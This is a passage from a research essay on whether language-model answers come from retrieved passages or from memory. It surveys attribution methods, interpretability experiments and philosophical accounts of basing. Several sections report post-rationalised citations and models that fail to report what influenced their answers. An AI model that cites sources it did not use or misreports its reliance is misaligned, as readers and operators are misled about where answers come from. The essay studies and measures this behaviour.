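The left-hand side is the logit of the probability, which can take any value, whereas a probability stays between 0 and 1. The weight $w_i$ is the source's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights, so most come out as zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

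Each weight is roughly the average effect of including a source, across many combinations of the others. This matters when two passages give the same date. Suppose a model with no memory of the bridge gives "1932" a probability of 0.97 with either passage or both, and 0.02 with neither. Leave-one-out scores both passages at zero, although nothing else supports the answer. In logits, the two probabilities are about 3.5 and −3.9. If we ignore the penalty, the linear fit gives each passage a weight of about 3.7, half the difference between them.

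Now suppose the model can also produce the date from memory, and would give "1932" a probability of 0.97 with no passages. Deleting text doesn't change the probability, so both weights are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that their method will identify no source if a model can already produce a fact from memory and doesn't rely on the context. That result is right for an answer from memory, but the weights would also be zero if the model had taken the date from a passage and could have produced it without one.

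### Several copies of one fact

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often documents repeat the facts that questions depend on. In a sample of questions about long documents, 19.5% concerned a fact that also appeared outside the place the benchmark listed. For financial reports, this was true of 14 of 26 questions.

The researchers then hid facts in the documents and asked the questions again. When the input contained another copy of the fact, 41–56% of the correct answers, depending on the model, stayed correct after the researchers hid the listed location but became wrong once they hid every copy they knew of. ContextCite divided the credit among the copies, as in the bridge example. A block of text whose fact had copies elsewhere received about a third of the usual score, while all the copies together received about as much as a single block normally would.

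Yuan and colleagues point out that hiding one copy of a fact tests whether the model needed that copy, and hiding every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test can show which copy the model read. The model's memory is in effect one more copy, and researchers can't hide it by changing the input.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) handles copies differently, deliberately moving credit from duplicated text to text whose information appears nowhere else. This suits someone who wants a short list of useful passages, but it would be a misleading measure of reliance. A passage the model had read could lose credit just because another passage agreed with it.

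### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

Leave-one-out and ContextCite follow the probability of one answer, while other methods compare the model's predictions for every possible next token. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that runs a model with and without its passages and picks out the answer tokens where the predictions differ most. The method then traces those tokens to particular passages by calculating how sensitive the predictions are to each word of the input.

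Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, remove one sentence at a time and measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ with the full input, $Q(t)$ is its probability without the sentence, and $M$ is the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{M(t)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t Q(t)\log\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}$$

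The divergence is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical and reaches its maximum of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, when no token is possible under both. Li and colleagues add up the divergences for all the answer's tokens and attribute the answer to the sentence with the highest total.

We can apply the formula to the three invented models from earlier, which all gave "1932" a probability of 0.97 with the passage. Without the passage, models A and B gave it 0.80 and model C gave it 0.02. If we treat all other answers as a single alternative, removing the passage produces a divergence of 0.04 for A and B and 0.58 for C. The divergence measures how far the passage moved the model's predictions, so, like the gain in log-probability, it can't distinguish A from B.

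Li and colleagues report that their method was about 10.7% more accurate on average than earlier ones. They counted a result as correct if the top-ranked sentence was the one the dataset marked as evidence. This shows that the method finds supporting sentences, but a program could also do that by comparing texts, without running the model that wrote the answer.

*ConSens* (Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) reduces the comparison to a single score for the whole answer. It is based on the answer's perplexity with and without the context. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns the words lower probability. For the answer "David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist", a passage about his work on proteins lowers the perplexity of "biochemist" from about 4,800 to 264. On a scale from −1 to 1, the answer scores 0.91 with that passage and −0.94 with a passage about a footballer called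 David Baker.

In three validation tests, this score reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93. OpenAI's models wrote the answers, but the perplexities came from a Llama model with one billion parameters. The score therefore measures whether the passage made the answer less surprising to the Llama model. If GPT-4o had ignored the passage and written the same answer from memory, the score would have been the same.

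### Ten methods on the same answers

Abbas and colleagues tested how well ten methods ranked answers from memory above answers from the passages, using answers they had already labelled with the substitution test. Their own method uses entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. They measured how much the entropy changed when they removed the passages, but only at the token that carried the disputed date or number. Two of the other methods, necessity and sufficiency, came from *SelfCite* (2025).

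| What the method measures | Methods | Mean AUROC on six models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in predictions at the disputed token | Change in entropy; Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.79 |
| Change in the likelihood of the whole sentence | ConSens; sentence likelihood | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of particular passages | Two versions of leave-one-out; necessity; sufficiency | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the answer | Entailment classifier | 0.51 |
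| Margins between likelihoods | TrustMargin | 0.46 |

The researchers ran ContextCite separately on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random deletions per answer. ContextCite scored 0.507 (interval 0.413 to 0.605), no better than guessing. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same answers.

Of the ten methods, only the researchers' own was designed to identify where an answer came from, and they tested their own versions of the others. The smallest model also raises the top figure slightly, but its very high scores are based on only six answers from memory. Without that model, the two best methods both average about 0.77.

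A sentence contains roughly a dozen tokens, and only one may carry the disputed date, so averaging over the sentence dilutes the signal. Scoring that token alone avoids the dilution, but the researchers knew which token to score because they had chosen the fact to edit. When they instead scored every number in each answer from Qwen2.5-7B and took the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

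Abbas and colleagues suggest two reasons why deletion does poorly. First, the remaining passages or the model's memory may supply the same value, which fits what Yuan and colleagues found. Second, deletion removes support for every possible value at once, without making the model choose between them. The second reason is less convincing, because they also tried shifting the passages' support towards a rival value, and the one informative version that didn't reuse the edit behind the labels reached only 0.656, slightly below its two controls.

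Trinh and colleagues controlled what models had learned by training three of them on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then asked the models questions with six pieces of text in the input, three from the training documents and three from documents left out of training. They adapted four methods, including ContextCite and a version of leave-one-out, to identify which pieces came from the training documents. The best result was 52% correct, while guessing would give 50%. This is weaker evidence about reliance, since a model can still use a text in its input after training on it. But it does show that a low score doesn't indicate that the model learned the content in training.

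### Why did the entailment classifiers fail?

Abbas and colleagues attribute the entailment result to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a citation that agrees with what it has written, so a check for agreement will pass. Their explanation holds when the model's memory and the passage agree.

This can't explain the researchers' own result, though, because they had edited the passages. Qwen2.5-7B gave 35 answers from memory, and the cited passage never contained the value it gave. For answers from the passages, the cited text contained the value 96.5% of the time. A good classifier should have rejected the answers whose dates didn't match, which would have separated the two groups easily. Instead, answers from memory received a higher average entailment score, 0.329 compared with 0.214. Restricting the check to the cited passage gave an AUROC of 0.532.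 The researchers tried three more entailment classifiers, which did little better.

The classifier missed a plain mismatch in the date, and both averages are low, so it also often failed to detect support when the date did match. Perhaps the sentences contained other details that no single passage gave, or the classifier relied more on topic and wording than on numbers.

Larger models are probably better at this. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) replaced a number in each true factual claim with a random one of the same length, then had eight models check the claims against evidence. With no examples in the prompt, the models rejected 79–97% of the altered claims, so most of them could detect that two numbers were different. They did worse on other changes. When the researchers hid the number behind "#" signs, which should also have led to rejection, no model rejected more than 26% of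 the claims.

A better checker would therefore probably have scored well above chance on the edited passages by detecting the conflict the researchers had created. But it would still not have been useful for detecting post-rationalised answers in ordinary RAG, where such an answer and its passage usually give the same date.

### What the model knew and what it used

The best methods compare a run of the model with the passages to a run without them. Abbas and colleagues also tested each run separately. With the passages present, the probability of the disputed token and the entropy at that position were almost useless, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58 on the five larger models. Without the passages, entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.77 on those models. The change in entropy between the two runs also averaged 0.77, so comparing the runs was essentially no better than using only the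 one without passages.

The researchers explain that a supporting passage makes a model confident whether or not it had already learned the fact, so the two kinds of answer look alike when the passage is present. They tested only the model's output probabilities, so its internal states might still contain information that distinguishes them. But the best evidence of how a model used its passages comes from a run without any, which should make us suspicious, because that run measures whether the model had already learned the answer.

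The figures for Qwen2.5-7B show how much this differs from use:

| Could the model give the original value without passages? | Kept it after the edit | Followed the edited passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes (220 cases) | 29 | 191 |
| No (205 cases) | 6 | 199 |

The model followed the passages in 87% of the cases where it knew the value. A detector that checked only whether the model knew the value would flag 29 of the 35 answers from memory and 191 of the 390 answers from the passages, giving an AUROC of about 0.67. The researchers' signal does better, at 0.776 overall, but much of its success may come from picking up whether the model knew the value. Its AUROC was only 0.651 among the values the model knew, compared with 0.812 among those it didn't, although just six answers in the latter group counted as coming from memory.

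Only for these known values could the model's memory and the passage each have produced the answer. If the model didn't know the date, there was little doubt that it came from the passage. The signal is therefore weakest where the source is most in doubt.

When a model has enough other support for an answer, deleting a passage leaves the answer unchanged. The answer's probability is a more sensitive measure, since it can fall slightly even when the answer stays the same. But a small drop could mean that the model took the date from the passage, or that it answered from memory and was slightly more confident because the passage agreed.

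The labels have a similar problem because they record only what the model did after the edit. A detector that matched them perfectly would predict how a model responds to contradiction, but it might not show where the model's original answers came from.

### Training models to report what they needed

Researchers can't see the probabilities of many commercial models, but they can still run a removal test by sampling whole answers. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with a suggested answer, then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. When a model followed the suggestion, they counted it as influential if the model gave the same answer at most once without it, and as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it.

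They then checked whether the models could report this influence themselves. Eleven frontier models had to end each answer by naming what they had relied on. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, and guessing would give 0.50. Most of them rarely mentioned a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini mentioned 71% of the suggestions that had changed its answer, but also 65% of those that had not.

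Zhou and colleagues trained four smaller models to name a source only when removing it would have changed the answer. Balanced accuracy rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training on suggestions alone made the models worse at reporting the influence of other kinds of information, so they also trained the models on retrieved passages, results from tools and answers from other AI systems.

The researchers say that their labels measure "dependence, not internal reliance". If a model reads "1932" in a passage but would have given that year anyway, the correct report under this training is that it relied on nothing. That report describes poorly how the model produced the answer, but it may suit a reader who wants to know how many sources agree, because the model's memory counts as a second source if it is independent of the passage. The report is much less useful to an operator who needs answers to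 change when documents are corrected.

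## Can a model's internals show which source it used?

Deleting or editing a passage changes the model's input, which may change how the model produces its answer. Researchers who have the model's weights can instead keep the text the same and change the model's internal states. In principle, this could show whether an answer relies on the passage or merely agrees with it, even when the passage and the model's memory both give 1932 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, because the model should use different internal pathways to read a year from a passage than to recall it from training.

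### Reading and recalling

A language model represents each token as a vector, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer $l$ makes two additions to the vector:

$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + v_{\text{attn}} + v_{\text{ffn}}$$

The first addition comes from the layer's attention heads. Each head weights every earlier token and copies information from the most heavily weighted ones to the current position. The second comes from a feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time. Feed-forward layers store much of what a model learned in training, roughly as patterns with information attached. When a vector matches a pattern, the layer adds the attached information.

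*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) calls these two parts the reading and recalling pathways. Only attention moves information between positions, so a date in a passage can't influence the answer unless some attention head carries it there.

Attention and feed-forward activity don't divide cleanly into reading and recall. A recalled date may also need an attention head to carry it from the bridge's name to the end of the sentence, and feed-forward layers process retrieved text too. Li and colleagues, whose method of scoring sentences by divergence appeared earlier, gave a small Qwen model a passage describing mosquitoes as having "a pair of wings". The model answered that a mosquito has two wings. In the last two layers, the probability of "two" rose after the feed-forward step, which might have been recalling a fact about mosquitoes or just turning "a pair" into "two".

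### Restoring and corrupting a state

Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of a model with the corresponding state from another run. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss used it to study what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation. They ran each question twice, each time with a document and a prompt telling the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. In the clean run, the document supported the answer, as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" does for a question about Uganda's capital. In the corrupted run, the document was a similar sentence about something else.

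To measure the tendency to cite, they took the logit (the raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities) of an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, and subtracted the logit of a full stop. If $D$ is this difference, the normalised score of a patch is

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises $D$ to 1. The score is 3/6, so this head restores half of the difference.

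Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests sufficiency. If the score is close to 1, that state alone was enough to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests necessity. If the score falls from 1 to nearly 0, the behaviour depended on that state.

The two tests can disagree. If a citation requires two states together, corrupting either one prevents it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either state is enough, restoring one brings the citation back, but corrupting only one makes no difference. The second pattern occurs when memory and the passage could each produce the answer, so a researcher who only corrupts states may conclude that neither source mattered. Restoring a state shows that it *can* produce the answer, much as Swain's theory concerns what a reason would have caused, but the state may have played no part in the original run.

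### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss found no single "citation head". The decision ran through many attention heads and feed-forward layers, in roughly these stages:

1. In the first layer, the feed-forward step adds information to the name "Uganda" in the document.
2. When "Uganda" appears again in the question, the model registers the match. The question has the same words in both runs, yet exchanging the internal state at this one word was enough to restore or break the citation.
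3. Many heads and feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, between layers 10 and 20, each add a little.
4. Later layers combine these signals near the end of the answer and favour the bracket over the full stop.

Corrupting some individual heads in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%. We would expect this if several conditions must all hold before the model cites.

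Van Dort and Heuss expected a faithful citation to depend heavily on the model's state at the answer word, "Kampala". That position did collect signals from earlier in the text, but its state was not among the strongest influences on the citation. They therefore think the citation may come from a separate heuristic, largely matching names.

The prompt asked the model to cite relevant documents, and every irrelevant document was about something else, so checking for the name was a good way to follow the instruction. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model still cited it, checking for the name would clearly not be enough to judge relevance.

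The researchers then tried to change the model's behaviour by scaling the outputs of the components they had found. Multiplying the components that favoured citation by 1.2 repaired more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying the necessary components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. Across all the questions, amplifying the components produced more correct citations but also slightly more unwanted ones, and a factor of 1.1 gave the best balance.

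They also tried the same components on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents. The unchanged model cited exactly the right documents in 0.1% of its answers, and a factor of 1.2 raised this to 2.4%. Answers that were both correct and correctly cited rose from 4 to 124 at a factor of 1.3. The large relative gain suggests that the components do more than handle one kind of sentence, but the model still failed on about 98% of the questions.

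These results come from one fairly small model, and the patching used short prompts built from a single template. Patching also identifies which components matter without showing how they are connected. Most importantly for distinguishing reliance from agreement, van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced "Kampala" or separate questions it could already answer from those that required a source. Many of their clean runs were probably agreement cases, since a model of this size can surely name the capital of Uganda without a source. The experiment studied the decision to cite, so it can't show which source the answer came from in any of these runs.

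### Switching between copying and recall

Other researchers have looked for the internal pathways that produce the answer itself, as in Yu and colleagues' *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). In 2024, Jin and colleagues proposed that each component contributes to either memory or context, but not both. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) disputes this, reporting that the same components carry a mixture of the two and behave differently depending on how strongly memory and context conflict. If so, switching off a "memory head" would also remove some of the information from the context. The paper's experiments used cases where memory and context conflict.

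In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) switched small models between the two routes. They gave the models sentences containing a false answer to a question. For a question about which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (it is in Antarctica), one sentence placed the ridge in the Americas, while another only mentioned the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. They averaged each model's internal states for each kind of sentence, and the difference between the two averages gave them a vector they could add to the model's states in later runs.

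Adding this vector made the models answer from memory more often, and subtracting it made them copy. On one set of questions, Gemma2-2B almost never gave the remembered answer when a confidently worded sentence contradicted it, but with the vector added, it did so up to 66% of the time. This took a vector ten times as strong as the one that induced copying, worked only when added at the position of the false answer, and made the text noticeably less fluent. Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall.

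These were all conflict cases, where the answer shows which route the model used. Making a model switch routes also doesn't show which one it would have used without the intervention.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tried to close that gap by swapping values that occur naturally in the model. They compared prompts such as "The grass is definitely purple" with prompts that described the same claim as an unverified rumour. Models were more likely to answer "purple" after the confident version. Using prompts whose claims were true, and so agreed with memory, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal states that tracked how authoritative the claim sounded. They then took prompts whose claims conflicted with memory and swapped the values along that direction between the confident and doubtful versions.

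Repeating the exchange across several layers reduced the difference between the two versions by 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models normally use something along that direction when choosing between sources. However, Shih and colleagues used agreement cases only to find the direction, and tested its effects only in conflict cases.

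They also found that a direction learned from facts about American states distinguished confident from doubtful claims about countries almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.995). But changing the values along it at any one layer shifted the model's choice of source by at most 1.4 percentage points, compared with a natural difference of about 45 points. A model can evidently contain a very clear signal that has little effect on its answers, which is a warning for anyone trying to identify a model's source from its internals. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because changes to a single layer also had smaller effects in the experiment with colours.

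### Detectors that read internal states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its internal state, such as which source the model is using. The main difficulty is finding examples with reliable labels. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) used prompts that contradicted the model's memory and labelled each run by the answer the model gave. A probe trained on these runs may learn how the model resolves a conflict, which would not help when the prompt and the model's memory do not conflict.

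Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflicts by giving the model only one usable source at a time. If a model could recall a name, they removed the name from the passage, so that a correct answer had to come from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in. On three models with seven or eight billion parameters, their probes distinguished the two cases with an F1 score of up to 0.96 (1 is perfect). Classifiers given only the passage text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so most of the signal came from the models' internal states.

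Brink and colleagues also ran the probe on agreement cases, where the answer was both in the paragraph and something the model could recall. The probe labelled 87.1% of these cases as coming from the context. They conclude that models overwhelmingly use the context when either source could supply the answer, and that the probe isn't merely detecting whether a fact is in memory.

The second conclusion seems right, but the first doesn't follow. In the training data, the answer was visible in the text in every example labelled "context" and hidden in every example labelled "memory". The probe may therefore have learned to detect whether the passage contains a usable answer, which it always does in agreement cases, even if the model ignores it. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers put the correct answer into an unrelated paragraph, where it was no use as evidence, which suggests that the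 answer's availability does affect the probe. The 87.1% can't be checked, because nobody knows the true source in the agreement cases.

The probe in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* aims only to detect conflicts with memory. It uses the internal differences mentioned earlier, which tend to be larger in later layers and which irrelevant text makes less distinct. A probe like this could help researchers find agreement cases, but it could not show which source the model used in each one.

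Dassen and colleagues used internal measurements to detect bad citations in long reports by two Llama models, with three and eight billion parameters. At the number in each citation, they calculated four scores:

- how closely the model's state resembled the parts of the documents it was attending to
- how much attention went to the very first token, which models seem to use when combining information
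- how large the feed-forward additions were
- whether the attention and feed-forward additions pointed in the same direction

A classifier using these scores reached an AUROC of 0.737 on the larger model. When it flagged a citation as bad, it was right only about a third of the time, because most citations were good.

Dassen and colleagues found that the third score, which measures feed-forward activity, was higher for correct citations in both models. This contradicts an earlier account, summarised by Jeripity Venkata, in which models go wrong because attention heads lose information from the text they are given or because feed-forward layers overwrite it with remembered facts. Dassen and colleagues suggest that memory was instead confirming the text.

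But a citation counted as "correct" here if another language model judged that the cited document supported the claim. Post-rationalisation could therefore produce the same pattern, since the feed-forward activity would probably be strong and the judge would mark the citation as correct. Dassen and colleagues reply that correct citations also showed close contact with the documents. That was true of the smaller model, but the score was inconsistent in the larger one. The study did not separate cases of agreement from cases of conflict, so it can't show which explanation is right.

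Li and colleagues found the sentence in the passage whose removal changed the answer most, then measured how much each attention head and feed-forward layer changed when that sentence was missing. The heads that changed most were mainly in the later layers. Switching off the top ten disturbed the model's predictions more than switching off ten random heads, though the effect of switching off random heads varied widely.

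This method finds components that respond to the passage. A component might respond because it carries the date from the text, or because the text triggered recall of the date. Li and colleagues didn't separate cases of agreement from cases of conflict either. They suggest that when every sentence has a very low score, the system should report that it used no passage. That report could be wrong in a case of agreement, for the same reason that removal tests can miss a passage the model used.

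### A trace that outlasts the document

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) came closest to studying agreement directly. The researchers asked four models simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with a one-sentence document in the input. Sometimes the document stated that the capital was Paris, and sometimes it was about Canada or the weather. The models answered "Paris" either way. The researchers then asked where the answer had come from. The models named the document if it had given the capital and their own knowledge if it hadn't.

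A model could correctly report which source it used just by looking back at the document. To test this, the researchers changed the model's cache after it answered and before it was asked about its source. The cache stores the states of earlier tokens for later ones to attend to. When they replaced a document about Canada with one about Paris, the report never changed, even though the model could quote the new document. When they instead swapped the stored states of the question and answer between two runs that had both answered "Paris", every report switched, even though the words and the document stayed the same.

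Those states therefore contain information about what happened while the model was answering. This fits the result for "Uganda", where the state at a word in the question helped determine the citation. It also means that a model can cite or report a source without making a fresh comparison of two texts.

Whenever a model gave "Paris" and named the document, a document stating the answer had been available, so the trace may record that the model used the document or only that a document gave the answer. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the two. They also kept only the runs in which the model gave the report they expected. That was reasonable for studying the mechanism, but it means the results don't show how accurate such reports are.

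A separate test altered the same kind of state while the model was still answering, this time with a document that named Tokyo. Depending on the model, 51–71% of answers switched from the document to memory, and 73–85% switched from memory to the document, even though the instructions favoured the original source. The trace is therefore connected to the choice of source when the document and memory conflict. It is still unknown whether the trace has the same role when they agree.

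### The experiment that agreement needs

None of these studies blocks one route in an agreement case while holding the other as it was. For the bridge, an experiment could go like this:

1. Run the model with a passage that gives 1932, and save its internal states. This is the intact run.
2. Run it again with the year replaced by neutral words of the same length, and a third time with an invented bridge that it can't remember. These runs provide replacement states.
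3. Block the passage route. Replace whatever attention heads carry out of the passage with what they carried when the year was missing, but hold the recall components exactly as they were in the intact run.
4. Block recall instead. Replace the recall components' outputs with those from the run with the invented bridge, and hold the passage route as it was in the intact run.
5. Block both routes. If the model still answers "1932", there is another route that the researchers have missed.

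The second step uses neutral words because a different year would create a conflict. Matching the length lets researchers copy states from one run to another without shifting their positions, as Afendulev and colleagues did.

Holding recall fixed is the important part, since this is what McCain's condition for an actual cause requires and what no change to the input can achieve. It is also worth repeating the third step without holding recall fixed, so that the model can turn to its memory once the passage is blocked. Assuming that the two routes are separable, four possible histories of the same answer would then give four different sets of results:

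| What happened in the intact run | Passage blocked, recall held fixed | Passage blocked, recall free to change | Recall blocked, passage route held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The passage gave the year, and memory was an idle backup | Answer lost | 1932 | 1932 |
| Memory gave the year, and the passage had no effect | 1932 | 1932 | Answer lost |
| Both gave the year, and either was enough | 1932 | 1932 | 1932 |
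| The passage prompted the model to recall the year | 1932 | Answer lost | Answer lost |

For the last row, the researchers would have to block the whole passage, not just its date, because any detail in it might have prompted the model to recall the answer. Real results would also be less clear-cut, so the researchers would compare normalised scores for "1932" instead of only checking whether the model still gives that answer.

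The recall components are hard to find. A researcher could locate them by patching runs that have no passage, but adding a passage may change how the model recalls information. Jeripity Venkata cites 2024 work in which six models, when given context, disregarded a learned answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the context was relevant. If components mix recalled information with information from the passage, as *Taming Knowledge Conflicts* reports, blocking recall will also impair the model's ability to read the passage.

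Researchers could measure that damage on questions where they know the source. If the date comes from a private report that wasn't in the model's training data, blocking recall should not change the answer. Blocking the passage should also have no effect when the passage is about something unrelated, such as the weather. If the method fails on these easy cases, researchers have no reason to trust it when the passage and the model's recall agree.

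### When a backup takes over

Suppose attention head A adds 4 to the logit of "1932" in the intact run, and head B, in a later layer, adds nothing. Researchers switch off head A, which changes the input to head B, and head B now adds 3. The logit has fallen by only 1, so head A appears to have contributed little, although it provided all of the support in the intact run.

Head B is a backup component. It creates the same problem as the person who switches on the lamp when the timer fails, but it is inside the model and nobody may know it exists. Memory as a whole can back up the passage, and each route may also contain smaller backups. For example, several heads may be able to copy the same date, so switching off any one of them doesn't change the answer, just as deleting one of two identical passages doesn't.

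In this example, holding head B at its original output solves the problem, and the logit falls by the full 4. But researchers have to hold every possible backup fixed, including those they haven't identified. If they freeze everything after head A except the final output, they measure only head A's direct effect and miss its effect through later components. A head that only passes the date to later components would then seem to do nothing.

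Researchers can also switch off several components together, but the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts* reports that interventions that work well separately can counteract each other when combined. Freezing or replacing states can also create combinations that never occur in an ordinary run, and the model may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to its sources.

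It is therefore safest to compare the same intervention with recall frozen and with recall free. If blocking the passage removes the answer only when recall is frozen, then recall probably supplied the answer as a backup when it was free. Researchers who ran only the free version would see the model still answer "1932" and might wrongly conclude that it had never used the passage.

### Can a circuit be a reason?

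Even a perfect map of these routes might seem to be the wrong kind of thing. Moore argues that people's beliefs can't be based on brain processes, and his arguments appear to apply just as well to attention heads. He gives four:

- **Logic.** A reason stands in a logical relation to the belief it supports. Neurons exchange electrical and chemical signals, which have no logical relations to anything.
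- **Access.** People can usually work out what their reasons are by reflecting. They can't find the neurons involved that way.
- **Revision.** People can reconsider their reasons, but they can't decide to change how their neurons fire.
- **Similar failures.** If a brain tumour or a drug causes a belief, the belief isn't based on the tumour or the drug. Moore thinks normal brain activity fails for the same reason, because it isn't a justifying reason either.

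One of Robert Audi's examples, taken from George Pappas, is close to an agreement case. A man is working out where a jigsaw piece goes. Technicians use a machine that controls his beliefs to make him believe that it fits in a certain place, which happens to be where his own reasoning was leading. The belief agrees with his evidence, but the machine caused it. Pappas allows that the man's reasoning might have caused it too, so Audi imagines a machine that also suppresses the normal connection between the man's reasons and his belief. He concludes that this man doesn't believe for a reason. Researchers who steer a model towards its document are in much the same position as the technicians, so an answer they induce isn't evidence of how the model normally relies on documents.

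Moore's conclusion leaves room for a reply, however, because he accepts that a reason can be realised in brain processes, as long as it causes the belief *because of* its content and its support for that belief. When someone believes a defendant is innocent because of the testimony, the testimony is the reason, even though neurons are involved at every step. Similarly, a model's answer is based on what the passage says, not on head 8 of layer 15, which is part of the circuit that carries that content to the answer.

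This reply doesn't show that a model has reasons in Moore's full sense, because he requires mental states and requires that the believer could in principle become aware of the reasons. But it does suggest that researchers should look for a circuit that carries "1932" to the answer when the passage gives it as the year the bridge opened, but not when the same number appears in a railway timetable. A circuit that responds equally to both is copying a number, even if the number is right.

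## What should groundedness require?

A developer who promises "grounded" answers could be promising any of four things:

- Support: the cited passage supports the answer.
- Contribution: the passage supports the answer and also helped to produce it.
- Tracking: the answer follows the passages when they change in ways that matter.
- Truthful labelling: the answer may come from anywhere, including the model's memory, as long as its label names the real source.

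A model that recalls the opening date of the Sydney Harbour Bridge from memory and then cites a page that agrees meets the first standard but not the second. Whether it meets the others depends on how it would respond to a corrected page and on what it tells the reader.

### Can a belief be justified without a basis?

Support is the easiest standard to check, because anyone with the two texts can do it. It ignores where answers come from, so it accepts every overdetermined answer that the passage supports. It corresponds to propositional justification and doesn't resemble any account of basing. Barry had propositional justification for expecting an A, but he expected one because he hoped for it, so most epistemologists would say that his belief wasn't justified.

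Silva, in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, disagrees with them. He starts with a moral case in which Jack feeds starving children only to get mildly exploitative favours from them later. Jack's motive is bad, but it was still permissible to feed them. Silva treats a justified belief as a permissible one, and asks why beliefs should meet a stricter rule than actions.

Silva then considers a case that philosophers often use against this view. Henry understands the arguments for evolution but stubbornly refuses to accept it until a tarot reader tells him it is true. Silva agrees that something has gone wrong, but he thinks the fault is Henry's and the belief itself can still be justified. Henry deserves no credit for his belief, and he doesn't know that evolution is true, because he is right only by luck.

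This describes a post-rationalised answer about the bridge quite well. The answer is fine, and any fault lies in the system that produced it. But an operator has to choose a system, so they need to know about any such fault.

Oliveira (2015), in *Non-Agential Permissibility in Epistemology*, rejects the comparison with Jack. He argues that the permissibility of beliefs, unlike moral permissibility, is not a notion about agents. Silva (2019), in *Response to Oliveira on Doxastic Justification and the Basing Relation*, replies that this defence of basing fails. He also suggests a different defence, on which most epistemologists may have been right to require a basis.

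In *What the Tortoise Should Do*, Titus and Carter explain justification without appealing to basing. On their theory, a belief is justified if it exercises a competence to know, which involves a practical respect for what knowing takes. They compare this to the gymnast Simone Biles crossing a beam, constantly adjusting her balance to what the beam requires without needing to think further about it. In another of their examples, someone who puts a cake in the oven, sets a timer and takes a nap is still baking, because they are disposed to do what the cake needs when the timer rings. A believer can similarly be disposed to respond to challenges while doing nothing at the moment. Basing a belief on reasons is one way to exercise the competence, but innate knowledge, if there is any, might not involve basing.

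A model that answers "1932" from a good memory, but would change its answer if someone corrected the page, is rather like the napping baker. If we judge the model by its competence, we should consider how it would respond to the correction, not whether it used the page this time. The theory therefore favours tracking over support alone. But the theory is about agents who aim at knowledge, and whether language models do that is as unclear as whether they have beliefs.

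### How the other standards treat an overdetermined answer

The three remaining standards roughly match the causal, counterfactual and doxastic theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes.

Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful if the cited passage contributed to the answer, a standard that resembles causal accounts such as Moser's and McCain's. The argument for it is that readers take a citation to mean that the answer came from the cited page. An overdetermined answer passes if the passage contributed to it, even though memory would have been enough, but fails if the passage was only a backup. The main drawback is that no current test can reliably separate these two cases. The standard also needs to require that the passage's *content* contributed. Otherwise it accepts a model that repeats "1932" only because the token is on the page.

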